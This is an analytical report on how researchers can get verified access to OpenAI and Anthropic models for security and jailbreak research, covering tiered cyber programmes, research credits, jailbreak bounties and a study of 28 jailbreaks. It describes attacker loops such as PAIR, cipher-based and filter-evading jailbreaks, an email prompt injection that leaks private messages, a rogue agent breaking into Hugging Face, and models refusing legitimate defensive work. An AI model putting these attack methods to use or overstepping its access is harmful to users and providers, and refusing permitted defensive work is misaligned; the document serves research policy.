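
Hagendorff and colleagues draw a different lesson from their results, urging developers to train models so that nobody can use them as jailbreak agents. Otherwise, they warn, each generation of reasoning models could undermine the safeguards of the one before. If Google and xAI followed this advice, a team repeating the study with their newer models could find that two of the four attackers refused. DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest success rate, would still be available to anyone who had downloaded it, including criminals. The advice might still be worth following because some people can only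 misuse models they can reach through a cheap API, but without some exception for approved researchers, it would leave academics with only the open attackers.

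## Verified access for security work at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic already loosen some safeguards for security work that involves hacking software, provided customers prove their identity and describe their work. For example, companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and the testers ask a model for much the same help as criminals would. These two schemes are the closest thing to a working research exemption, and they have run long enough to attract complaints.

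### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work by itself for hours or days. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone who plans to exploit them. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to detect suspicious activity. The company accepted that these measures might obstruct legitimate security work until it had calibrated them.

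OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* listed the ways into the programme. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI hoped very few users would need any of this. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the identity check required a photo of a government-issued document, which the company Persona processed.

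*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which OpenAI published on 14 April, announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to be more permissive about security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that only users who passed the strictest verification would get access to the new model, and that some partners had complained of refusals from earlier models. Anthropic had given its strongest hacking model at the time, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, though OpenAI also limited its new model at first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

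With GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI went further than the February arrangement and lowered two of the four barriers for its most trusted customers. Verified customers can get a looser filter, and fine-tuning also changes what the model itself will do.

OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, according to its announcement, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In June it made that model more permissive and started a partner programme that let security vendors use GPT-5.5 in the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

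In August, OpenAI also reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In late November 2026, it described the levels of access as follows.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The Blue models, plus Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra |
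| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Intended work | Code review and patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits |

An academic who applies alone can therefore get fewer refusals on somewhat older models, but not on Astra or anything released since. If Panfilov and colleagues are right that more capable attackers succeed more often, this restriction to older models would weaken any attacker model she built. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra to the Blue tier.

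### What OpenAI's approval changes

OpenAI requires individual applicants to be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Since 1 October 2026, it has required the key from existing members too. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

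After approval, the owner of an API account must still enable Daybreak for a particular project. Each request can then specify which level of access it needs. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, a request that omits this setting gets the standard safeguards. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI warns that an ordinary reply from the model doesn't prove that Daybreak is on. A researcher who forgot the setting could therefore run a whole experiment under the standard safeguards and conclude that the model refuses a great deal. Researchers can record the setting and report it in a paper, so that other approved researchers can at least reproduce that part of the experiment.

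Even after approval, OpenAI's systems may stop a request, slow it down or send it to a weaker model, and the model may decline to help. OpenAI says the possible reasons include that a request seems offensive in nature or "too ambiguous to safely complete". Daybreak also doesn't guarantee zero data retention, a separate arrangement under which a provider doesn't keep customers' prompts and answers.

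Approved users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies and must accept a separate policy on cyber abuse. That policy forbids compromising the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". It also covers dual-use work, which can serve attack or defence, if the user has malicious intent or exceeds the permission given by the system's owner. Users may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

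OpenAI will remove the specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after the preview began. A study that used the model as an attacker could be impossible to repeat by the time it is published.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's scheme started as a way to report mistaken blocks. In an early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic invited customers to apply if its cyber safeguards were blocking work they believed was legitimate. Organisations with zero data retention could not join.

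By July 2026 Anthropic had divided blocked requests into two groups, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. It blocked prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or copying data out of a system on a large scale, even for verified users. It would unblock high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive security tools, for verified users with a legitimate defensive purpose. The verification programme was free and had a single level of access, and Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days.

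Anthropic replaced this with three tiers in October. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood at the start of December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work covered | Malware analysis, incident response, finding and confirming flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, building offensive tools and exploits | Testing critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
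| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. In June, only a few vetted partners could use Mythos 5. An independent researcher can now apply for Mythos 5.1 with a passport and a selfie, though she must buy extra usage to run it on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan. The programme does not adjust the safeguards on Claude Fable, the version for the general public.

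Red Team Access, the tier that covers building attacks, has much stricter requirements. The organisation must attest that it uses phishing-resistant sign-in methods, controls its staff's devices, restricts outgoing network traffic and runs background checks. Anthropic also lists the evidence it wants from in-house red teams, established security firms, smaller testing firms and government red teams. Universities can apply as organisations, but the list has no entry for research groups. The closest is the in-house team, which must show that its organisation has a security programme (through a recognised certificate, for example) and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A university's computer security office could probably meet these requirements, but a machine learning laboratory whose students work on their own laptops would find it harder.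 Anthropic does accept published research or conference talks as evidence of a team's skill.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, unless their organisation already has an exemption, and by default its staff review the requests that automated systems flag. It can also narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Longpre and colleagues criticised similar wording in 2024.

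In an October version of the same page, Anthropic said it might reject an organisation whose main business isn't defensive security, whose identity it can't confirm, or that works mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, so a researcher could be turned down because of the country her university is in, whatever the merits of her project.

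Both companies have similar programs for biology. Anthropic mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program gives selected institutions less restricted answers but still blocks help with weapons.

### Whether attacks on AI systems count

Neither company says whether the systems that verified users may attack include AI models. Both list "red teaming" alongside penetration testing and exploit development, so they almost certainly mean the older practice of simulating an attack on an organisation's computers.

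OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse suggests that the programmes fit attacks on software containing a language model much better than they fit jailbreaks for harmful text, the kind most studies of attacker models measure. For example, a tester might hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant to forward her the owner's private messages. That breaches confidentiality in the ordinary sense, and a security team would treat it like any other application flaw. If she instead gets a chatbot to write a racist job advertisement, no private data leaks and the service keeps running. Few security professionals would call that a breach of the chatbot's integrity, though she could argue that it is one.

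One member's announcement is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't reject AI as a subject. In June, the data security company Cyberhaven (2026) wrote that Anthropic had selected it for the programme and that its research under it would include the security challenges of generative and agentic AI. Cyberhaven's other listed topics were leaks of sensitive data and insider threats, so it may have meant employees pasting secrets into chatbots. It didn't say that Claude would write jailbreaks.

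Daniel, the imaginary researcher who uses Claude to write jailbreaks for ChatGPT, could get only Defense Access as an individual, and writing attacks falls under Red Team Access. His university could apply for that, but by default the programme covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, which would exclude ChatGPT. Anthropic makes an exception for independent bug bounty research within the bounty's rules, so Daniel's best hope would be an OpenAI bounty that covers jailbreaks.

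Anthropic also approves some security firms to use Claude on their customers' systems. It approves each service separately, and only if the firm's own staff operate the model and the customer sees only the finished work. If OpenAI hired such a firm to test ChatGPT, the work would fit these terms. Few academics could use this route, because few work for the company whose model they are attacking.

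Approval wouldn't change the written rules either, since Anthropic's usage policy "still applies in full". Even a firm that OpenAI had hired and Anthropic had verified could break the policy's clause on other platforms' guardrails by using Claude to test OpenAI's models. OpenAI's rules create less of a problem for using its models to test Claude. If Anthropic authorised the test, a team with Daybreak Red would meet OpenAI's condition of explicit permission, and the test would no longer be unsolicited.

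The simplest case is a researcher who attacks a target she controls, such as an open model on her own machine. Both programmes cover this, at least if jailbreaking counts as security work. But the usage policies barely restrict it anyway, so verified access would only reduce interruptions. That could still be useful with Claude, whose cyber filter may react to an attacker's instructions.

How much verified access helped would depend on the subjects in her test set. Suppose she has 50 harmful requests, of which 10 are about malware, 10 about pathogens and 30 about fraud, harassment and similar topics. Anthropic's programme adjusts only cyber safeguards, so it would unblock at most the 10 malware requests. The biology filter would still stop the pathogen requests, and the model itself could still refuse any of the 50. Even the malware requests might fail, because Anthropic prohibits "any request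 with stated malicious intent" in every tier. In a loop like PAIR, the attacker's instructions include an explicit harmful goal, and an automated filter may not detect that the goal is part of an experiment.

### Complaints and moves to open models

In July 2026, security researchers began to say publicly that the safeguards were driving them away. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes how limits meant for malicious hackers were also hindering network defenders and people who study attacks professionally. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French report, says some researchers had left American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, which they could run locally and use more flexibly. Neither report gives figures on how many researchers had moved, so they are better evidence of the complaint than of how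 common it is.

The best-documented case involves the model-sharing company Hugging Face. In July, an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into its systems. The leading American models declined to analyse the data from the attack for Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. They couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu AI in Beijing.

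Hugging Face tried closed models, gave them up and stated the reason, which is the kind of evidence missing from the published jailbreak studies. The models refused its requests, and refusal was also why Panfilov and colleagues chose unlocked attackers. Terms of service and account suspensions played no part. The parallel is limited because Hugging Face was reading records of an attack, not writing new attacks, and it has a commercial interest in open models. Its co-founder, Clement Delangue, used the episode to argue that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones".

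Trusted Access for Cyber had existed for more than five months by then, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. A program that requires advance approval is of little use to someone who first needs it in an emergency. This is less of a problem for academic jailbreak research, since a team can usually apply months before an experiment.

Outside experts disagreed about the lesson. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep access to capable models puts them at a disadvantage, which would grow as open models improve. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, agreed that the safeguards were giving competitors an opening but thought removing them was the wrong response. He wanted companies to decide who gets which capabilities instead of applying the same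 refusals to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved in that direction, with two tiers in August and three in October.

In *The safety penalty*, Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, advised organisations to monitor how often their models refuse and to plan accordingly. It also pointed out that most security teams can't realistically run the most capable kind of model themselves. Jailbreak researchers can switch more easily, because a modest open model can be enough to write the attacks, as the studies by Franco and by Tan and colleagues showed. Even minor obstacles may therefore be enough to make them leave, and a provider that wanted them back would have to offer them more than it offers defenders.

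### Five researchers who lost access

Five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their access to Trusted Access for Cyber in August, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI told one of them that the cause was "an issue on our end" and asked those affected to verify their identity again. OpenAI also paused some of its model training that month, but SentiSense found no evidence that the two decisions were connected.

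In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI confirms the error and apologises for it, but doesn't make entirely clear what went wrong. It says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. The more natural reading is that the original checks were faulty and OpenAI withdrew approvals it no longer trusted. That would explain why it asked people to reapply under its current requirements and didn't promise to restore their access. The wording could also mean that the removals were accidental.

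Some users who lost access could not regain it by reapplying. *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, is by a member who had held approved access for more than a month. Support staff confirmed a technical issue and told the member to apply again. The new check returned a message that the person's identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible, and support said it couldn't reset the check or change the result. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another member described the same message on 19 August. This person also could no longer open old conversations in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

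Verification had already caused trouble in July, when a security researcher at a large company posted *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. He wrote that Anthropic's programme had accepted him instantly, but OpenAI's had rejected him even though Persona had confirmed his identity, and support had no way to escalate the case. These posts come from people with a grievance, and applicants who had no trouble had little reason to write. Still, the posts are consistent with OpenAI's own guide, which says that support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

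Nobody in these accounts had been accused of misuse. They lost access through an identity check, so their cases differ from the suspensions that Longpre and colleagues collected. But OpenAI offered these members only a new application, which is less than the reinstatement and appeal in the 2024 proposal. Anthropic's July page had an appeal form for rejected applicants and for members who were still being blocked. According to its current page, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

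A doctoral student who lost approval halfway through an experiment could be worse off than if she had never had it. She would have to finish without the model with reduced refusals, so the results from the two halves wouldn't be comparable.

### What a jailbreak programme could copy

Much of this system would also work for researchers who write jailbreaks. Identity checks work the same way whatever the applicant studies, and they make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Tiers let a company give modest access quickly and vet the few people who want more. Both companies approve access by project, which would let a university separate one laboratory's attacker loop from the rest of its account, though neither company promises that a problem in one project won't affect the others.

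OpenAI's cyber models are also a useful precedent for a model that writes jailbreaks but still refuses to explain nerve agents. The company trained a permissive version of GPT-5.4 within about ten weeks of launching its access programme, and it has kept producing new ones. Training a model to write jailbreaks looks like a similar task, though it might be harder because the model has to discuss the harmful request that the jailbreak is meant to get answered.

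The requirement to prove permission is harder to apply to jailbreak research. A bank's own red team can show that the bank approved a test, and an outside tester can produce a contract. Daniel would need proof from OpenAI that Anthropic could check, and neither company has a procedure for that. For bug bounties, Anthropic doesn't require an individual letter from a member who follows the bounty's published rules. If AI companies published similar rules for jailbreak research on their models, each could accept the others' rules as permission. Anthropic would also have to amend its clause on other platforms' guardrails.

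The providers would also have to ask for different evidence of trustworthiness. Certificates in penetration testing and credits for finding software flaws are weak evidence that someone should be allowed to write jailbreaks. Publications, a supervisor's confirmation or a record of responsibly reported jailbreaks would be better, and universities could vouch for their researchers, as the 2024 proposal suggested.

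A flaw in a bank's website usually stops being a problem once the bank repairs it, but a jailbreak written for ChatGPT may also work on the model that wrote it. A provider that approved the work might therefore reasonably insist on being told about the jailbreak before publication, even if its target was another company's model.

Commercial incentives may be the largest difference. Security firms pay for access, defend the providers' customers and have drawn press coverage with their complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic can present their programmes as helping defenders stay ahead of criminals. A university group that uses Claude to find weaknesses in ChatGPT brings Anthropic little revenue and mostly helps a competitor.

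## Research credits and jailbreak bounties

Academics who can't get verified cyber access might turn to credit programmes, which give researchers free use of a company's models, or jailbreak bounties, which pay people to break those models. Credits, including those from a "researcher access program", cover usage but don't exempt researchers from the company's rules. A bounty authorises attacks, but only on one company's model and usually on one subject.

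### What the credits pay for

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits to spend on any of its public models within a year. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the offer to people at universities and other research organisations, and to research nonprofits, in countries where OpenAI sells its API. Staff review applications in March, June, September and December, and the credits arrive four to six weeks after each review. A student who applies in early April might not receive them until August. If she moves to another university, she has to apply again.

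OpenAI invites research on attacks. Its *Researcher Access Program application* lists topics of interest that include how people could misuse the API and which kinds of red teaming would help developers, and its application portal adds how robust models are to adversarial inputs. But grant holders are "still bound to our Usage Policies". In response to the FAQ entry "I think my account got banned because of the research I was doing", OpenAI says researchers can appeal if they believe the ban was a mistake. They could cite the approved application in their appeal, but OpenAI doesn't promise to take it into account.

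Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a scheme that gives $1,000 in credits for safety and alignment research that the company considers a priority. Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month, and applicants who hear nothing have been rejected. Anthropic sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week. The credits don't cover unreleased models or fine-tuning.

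On jailbreak research, Anthropic says that participants "*are not exempt*" from the usage policy and that it will act whenever an organisation's prompts reach its violation rate thresholds. It also advises research programmes with many members to share one account, so one student's attacker loop could have consequences for everyone. Because the threshold is a rate, though, colleagues' ordinary requests would lower the account's overall figure.

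$1,000 in credits is enough for a small study. PAIR needs at most 4,500 drafts for 50 requests, so the credits allow about 22 cents per draft. For PAIR on all of Franco's benchmark, they allow about a seventh of a cent per draft. Credits from one company can't be used for a target or judge model from another.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger scheme for scientific and mathematical research. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), it will give 100,000 academics free use of OpenAI's most advanced models through 2027. Each academic can invite four collaborators from the same institution. The scheme provides ChatGPT, whose terms rule out an automated attacker loop.

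Credits remove none of the four barriers. Grant holders get the same model, refusals and filters as paying customers, and the company can suspend them for the same reasons.

### The route through an Anthropic employee

Anthropic's usage policy requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking, and the help page on credits describes a way to get it. A researcher who already collaborates closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process for an exemption. If Anthropic approves, it labels the account.

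This may be the most useful arrangement either company offers for writing jailbreaks with a closed model. Anthropic describes it as an exemption from the usage policy and doesn't limit it to attacks on Claude. So it could lift the clause on other companies' guardrails, which is the main written obstacle for Daniel, the imaginary researcher who uses Claude to attack ChatGPT. Anthropic's enforcement staff presumably also know from the label to expect hostile prompts. Anthropic doesn't say that the exemption changes what Claude refuses or what the filters block, so Daniel might still need an attacker model that complies.

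Applicants would also formally need a connection to an Anthropic employee. Longpre and colleagues had the impression in 2024 that knowing OpenAI's staff helped people get into its programmes. Anthropic's requirement is a reasonable way to check that someone is genuine, since the employee knows the person and the project. But it excludes most academics, and a researcher who plans to criticise Anthropic may not want her access to depend on one of its employees.

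### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty doesn't accept jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), it pays for problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* gives two examples of jailbreaks that earn nothing: making a model use rude language, and extracting information that is easy to find with a search engine. For some kinds of harm, OpenAI runs private campaigns and invites researchers to apply.

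These campaigns focus mainly on biology. OpenAI (2025) opened one that July and another in August, each with ten questions and a top prize of $25,000. Both also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten with several prompts.

The next campaign opened on 23 April 2026 and covered GPT-5.5, but only in the desktop version of Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five biosafety questions and offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success. The published terms no longer included a fixed prize for using several prompts.

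OpenAI was looking for a universal jailbreak, which someone could reuse for each step of a dangerous project. A bounty like this is a poor source of attack success rates because it pays only for the best attack anyone finds, and measuring a model's safety also requires counting failed attempts.

OpenAI invited a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers" and took applications until 22 June. According to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, OpenAI wanted people with experience in AI red teaming, security or biosafety. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and a summary of their experience. Successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the April round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

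On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a continuing private programme and raised the prize for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applications now have no deadline. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it would tell researchers in the programme about later changes, so outsiders may not know whether it covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's bounty

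Anthropic has also moved from short campaigns to a standing programme. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safety system. In early 2025 it held a public challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and only one passed every level with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then offered up to $25,000 for breaking new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before their release.

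Anthropic's current programme pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) limits rewards to attacks that get past Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for dangerous content, and extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic shares the questions only with accepted participants. Researchers apply through a form, join through HackerOne and open an API account under a HackerOne email address.

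Anthropic also gives participants free use of the model through a special alias. The alias has the same filters as Anthropic's most advanced public model. Anthropic wants to test these filters and whether its monitoring notices the attacks. Participants have permission to attack the model only through the alias, and only for "authorized red-teaming activities."

Under the confidentiality terms, participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose the questions, details of the filters, information about the models or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever participants submit.

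Anthropic's rules are much more open for ordinary software flaws. In the May 2026 version of its security bounty, Anthropic "fully" supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, asks only that they agree on the timing with the company, and promises not to sue people who follow the rules in good faith. It also says it will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The bounty excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic invites researchers to report those by email, but the legal promise probably doesn't cover the testing that produced them.

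Anthropic has some reason to treat the two differently, since a jailbreak may keep working in a slightly altered form after a fix. Around 1 July 2026, Anthropic announced a separate HackerOne channel for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks (Quartz, 2026). The severity scale it proposed at the same time includes a score for how easily criminals could obtain the technique, which ranges from zero for a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential to the top score for a public one. Publication can therefore make the same attack more serious on that scale. This is an argument for delaying publication, which the 2024 safe harbour proposal also accepted, but Anthropic's bounty sets no date after which a participant may publish.

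### Who may write the attacks

Neither company specifies in its published terms for these bounties whether an entrant may use a language model to write the jailbreaks. The answer therefore depends on the usage policies and on who owns the attacking model.

An entrant in Anthropic's bounty has a good argument that she is allowed to use Claude to draft jailbreaks. Anthropic has authorised her to attack Claude through a free alias, and asking that alias for a draft is plausibly part of the red teaming. The request may fail, though, because the alias runs the filters she is trying to beat, and they could block a request that contains one of the harmful biological questions before Claude writes anything. Using Claude through her normal account is riskier, since Anthropic ties its permission to the alias.

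Using a GPT model looks permissible under OpenAI's rules, since Anthropic has solicited the test. Using Gemini would still depend on Google's exception for scientific work.

The hardest case is an entrant in OpenAI's biology bounty who uses Claude, because OpenAI can't waive Anthropic's clause on other companies' guardrails. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty tells researchers who test connections to outside tools to respect the terms of the companies involved, so OpenAI probably doesn't mean to excuse its biology testers from Anthropic's terms.

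Using any rival's model also creates a confidentiality problem. To write attacks on Claude, Gemini would need the secret questions, or at least a close description of them, and Google logs what API customers send. Giving Google the questions arguably discloses them. In a loop like PAIR, Google would also receive the drafts and Claude's answers, as would the provider of a closed judge. An open attacker on the entrant's own machine sends nothing to a third company and has no biology filter. The bounties therefore give entrants a strong reason to use an open attacker, even though neither company asks them to.

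A standard attacker loop would also need changes, because PAIR writes a separate prompt for each request, while the bounties reward one technique that works on all of them. An entrant could have the attacker draft a single prompt, try it on all five of OpenAI's questions, and tell the attacker how many were answered. This is simple to program with Anthropic's API account, but OpenAI's April round ran only in a desktop application, so an entrant would probably have had to paste in each draft by hand.

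### The study of 28 jailbreaks

Since participants can't publish their attacks, the best public evidence of what they find comes from Anthropic. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), by four Anthropic researchers, tested whether a jailbreak makes a model perform worse, a loss earlier researchers had called the "jailbreak tax". If a model normally answers 60% of a test correctly and a jailbroken copy answers 45%, the tax is a quarter of the model's performance. A large tax would be reassuring, since criminals who broke the safeguards would get poor answers.

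Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology tests, using five Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, uses an automated search to find strings of text that get a request past a filter. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its performance under this attack. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack got 92–100% of exchanges past Anthropic's filter on the three models that have one. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

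Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues catalogue, 15 came from Anthropic's bounty, 5 from testers at the British and American governments' AI institutes, and 8 from published work. Nineteen use ciphers. One bounty entrant encoded the question as chess openings, and another hid the letters in a modified Fibonacci sequence. The researchers write that each jailbreak "requires no LLM to construct", because it is a template that anyone can wrap around a question.

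The bounty therefore seems to produce attacks very different from those an attacker model writes. This is probably partly because requiring universal jailbreaks favours reusable tricks. Zhu and colleagues may also have picked attacks that were easy to apply to hundreds of test questions. An entrant could still have used a model to come up with the chess cipher, and the catalogue wouldn't show it.

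Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikolić and others in which the jailbreak tax on older models exceeded 90% for some attacks that use a language model to rephrase the request, such as PAIR and TAP. The 28 jailbreaks include no attacks of this kind, so the results don't show whether a current Claude model would give useful answers to prompts written by an attacker model. An academic group could test that with PAIR and the same biology questions, but would need Anthropic's authorisation to attack Claude.

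Outsiders can study the 28 jailbreaks only in part. The paper describes each in a line or two and withholds the full templates to prevent misuse. Another lab could rerun the published attacks and perhaps rebuild a simple cipher from its description, but it couldn't recover the wording around the cipher. The authors list their reliance on one model family as a limitation and hope others will replicate the trend. Nobody outside Anthropic is likely to have all 28 attacks, so an independent group probably can't run the same set on GPT-5.6 or Gemini. The entrant who invented the chess cipher can't publish it without Anthropic's consent.

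Most of the 28 templates don't defeat Anthropic's current filters, which weakens the case for keeping them secret. They might still work on models with weaker filters, including open ones. Zhu and colleagues don't propose a compromise, but a reasonable one would be to share the templates with vetted academics, as companies already do with some sensitive data.

### What an academic study would need

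Suppose Daniel wants to compare Claude and an uncensored open model as attackers. He has 50 harmful requests, ten each on biology, malware, fraud, harassment and misinformation, and will test them against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which makes 150 request-target pairs per attacker. He intends to publish the results, including the prompts that worked.

| Route | Permission to attack | Publication | Subjects | Targets it authorises |
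|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI credits | None | Subject to OpenAI's sharing and publication policy | Those the usage policies allow | None |
| Anthropic credits | None | No non-disclosure agreement in the published terms | Safety and alignment topics within the usage policy | None |
| Exemption through an Anthropic employee | If Anthropic approves | No published terms | No published limit | Claude; other companies' models need their owners' consent |
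| OpenAI's biology bounty | Yes | Under a non-disclosure agreement | Biology | GPT-5.6 after 27 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's bounty | Yes, through the alias | Only with Anthropic's consent | Biology | The latest Claude model |

OpenAI's bounty would cover at most the 10 biology requests against ChatGPT, or 10 of the 150 pairs. Adding Anthropic's would bring that to 20. Each company chooses its own questions, so he couldn't give both targets the same ones. He would also need both companies' permission to publish the comparison. The bounties pay for a universal jailbreak, which isn't what he is measuring.

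The exemption through an Anthropic employee would come closest to permitting the use of closed models to write jailbreaks. The researcher would still need OpenAI's and Google's agreement to use their models, and the filters could still distort Claude's results on biology and malware. With the exemption, credits could pay for some of the drafts.

Daniel also needs an attacker that stays the same. The alias in Anthropic's bounty is unsuitable because it follows the company's latest model. OpenAI's credits last for a year, which is long enough for an experiment but not for a replication two years later. In special cases, Anthropic gives researchers API access to certain retired models at the normal price, through a separate form. This could let another team rerun Daniel's attacker after Anthropic retires it. But Anthropic decides which models and requests qualify, and it doesn't promise to run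 an old model with the filters it had during the original experiment.
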